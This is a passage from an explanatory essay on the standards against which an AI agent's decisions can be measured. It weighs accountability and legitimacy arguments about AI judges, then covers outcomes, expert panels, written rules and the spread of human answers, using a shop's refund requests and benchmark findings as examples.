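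Accountability is a different kind of reason, because a person who makes a decision can explain it to the customer, answer for it to a manager and face consequences for getting it wrong. Posner and Saran point out that a perfect imitation of human judges would make accountability harder, because it would have to be swayed by sympathy while giving purely legal reasons. They doubt that any democracy would accept such a machine. The human judges did the same, but people can question them, overrule them on appeal and, in some places, vote them out.

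Legitimacy matters most where a decision uses public power. Citizens have some influence over who becomes a judge, and Posner and Saran doubt that citizens would accept a machine over which they had no influence. Judges also differ, which lets courts try out different views of an unclear law before one prevails, whereas thousands of copies of one model would apply the same view everywhere. Posner and Saran's 2025 essay, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, concluded that AI should support human judging and not try to replicate it. Their later papers leave room for AI to settle minor disputes under clear rules, subject to review by a human judge.

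Accountability and legitimacy are arguments about who should have the final say, and they don't show that the person's decision is correct. Only the argument from missing knowledge gives a reason to mark an agent wrong whenever it differs from the person. A court could sensibly require a human judge to sign every ruling and still measure an AI system's accuracy against something other than that judge's opinion.

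### Choosing another standard

**Outcomes** are the best standard when they arrive soon, depend mainly on the decision, and can be observed whichever way the decision went. Fraudulent refund claims nearly meet these conditions, apart from the selective labels problem. Outcomes are a poor way to judge a single decision, because a sensible choice can turn out badly.

People also find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. For *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers looked at 100 choices between two directions in a long task, then saw how each direction had turned out. Of the 172 clear preferences they gave afterwards, 170 matched the answer the test counted as correct. This shows that the recorded results were easy to read, but it is little evidence that anyone could have known the better direction in advance. An agent should be judged only on what it could have known when it decided.

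Expert panels suit cases where finding the right answer takes skill, such as deciding whether a photograph shows damage that happened in transit. They work only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. In one version of the accident case, 75% of the judges followed the law, so a majority of five such judges voting independently would follow it about 90% of the time. In another version, only 18% followed it, so a majority of five would do so about 4% of the time. If the 18% were right, adding judges would make the standard less reliable.

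Written rules take the least work to use as a standard, and they are fair to use where the rule is clear and the organisation really wants it applied, as with the 30-day limit. Problems arise when an organisation breaks a rule into factual questions and applies it mechanically to the answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people who label the facts of a case produce different results from people who judge whether somebody broke the rule, and that the factual labels tend to make the system harsher. A clerk may agree that a box was open and that the policy excludes opened goods, yet not think that a customer who opened it to check for damage has broken the policy. If the shop wants to know whether requests comply with the policy, it should ask its clerks exactly that.

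**The full spread of human answers** suits cases in which competent people disagree for good reasons. The finance teams' nonstandard error is a spread of this kind. To avoid counting legitimate differences as errors, the shop could accept any action that a fair share of its experienced clerks would choose, say two out of seven, as long as it broke no firm rule. A wide spread is also a reason to send that kind of case to a person or to write a clearer policy. But the spread also includes mistakes, so someone has to look at why people chose each answer as well as how many did.

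When it isn't obvious which standard to use, the evaluator can try two and see whether the conclusion changes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can recognise weak research proposals. Its labels came from reviews at a machine learning conference, where reviewers saw the finished results as well as the plan. To check whether this was unfair to the models, experts judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models wrongly approved 65.3% of the weak proposals by the reviewers' labels and 64.8% by the experts' labels, so their excessive optimism did not depend on which group set the standard.

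The shop may need all four standards for one set of refund requests. It can score fraud checks against what the warehouse finds, deadlines against the written policy, and damage claims against a panel of supervisors. For goodwill exceptions, it can record how its clerks' decisions split and have a manager decide how much freedom the agent should have. The shop should report which standard it used for each kind of decision.
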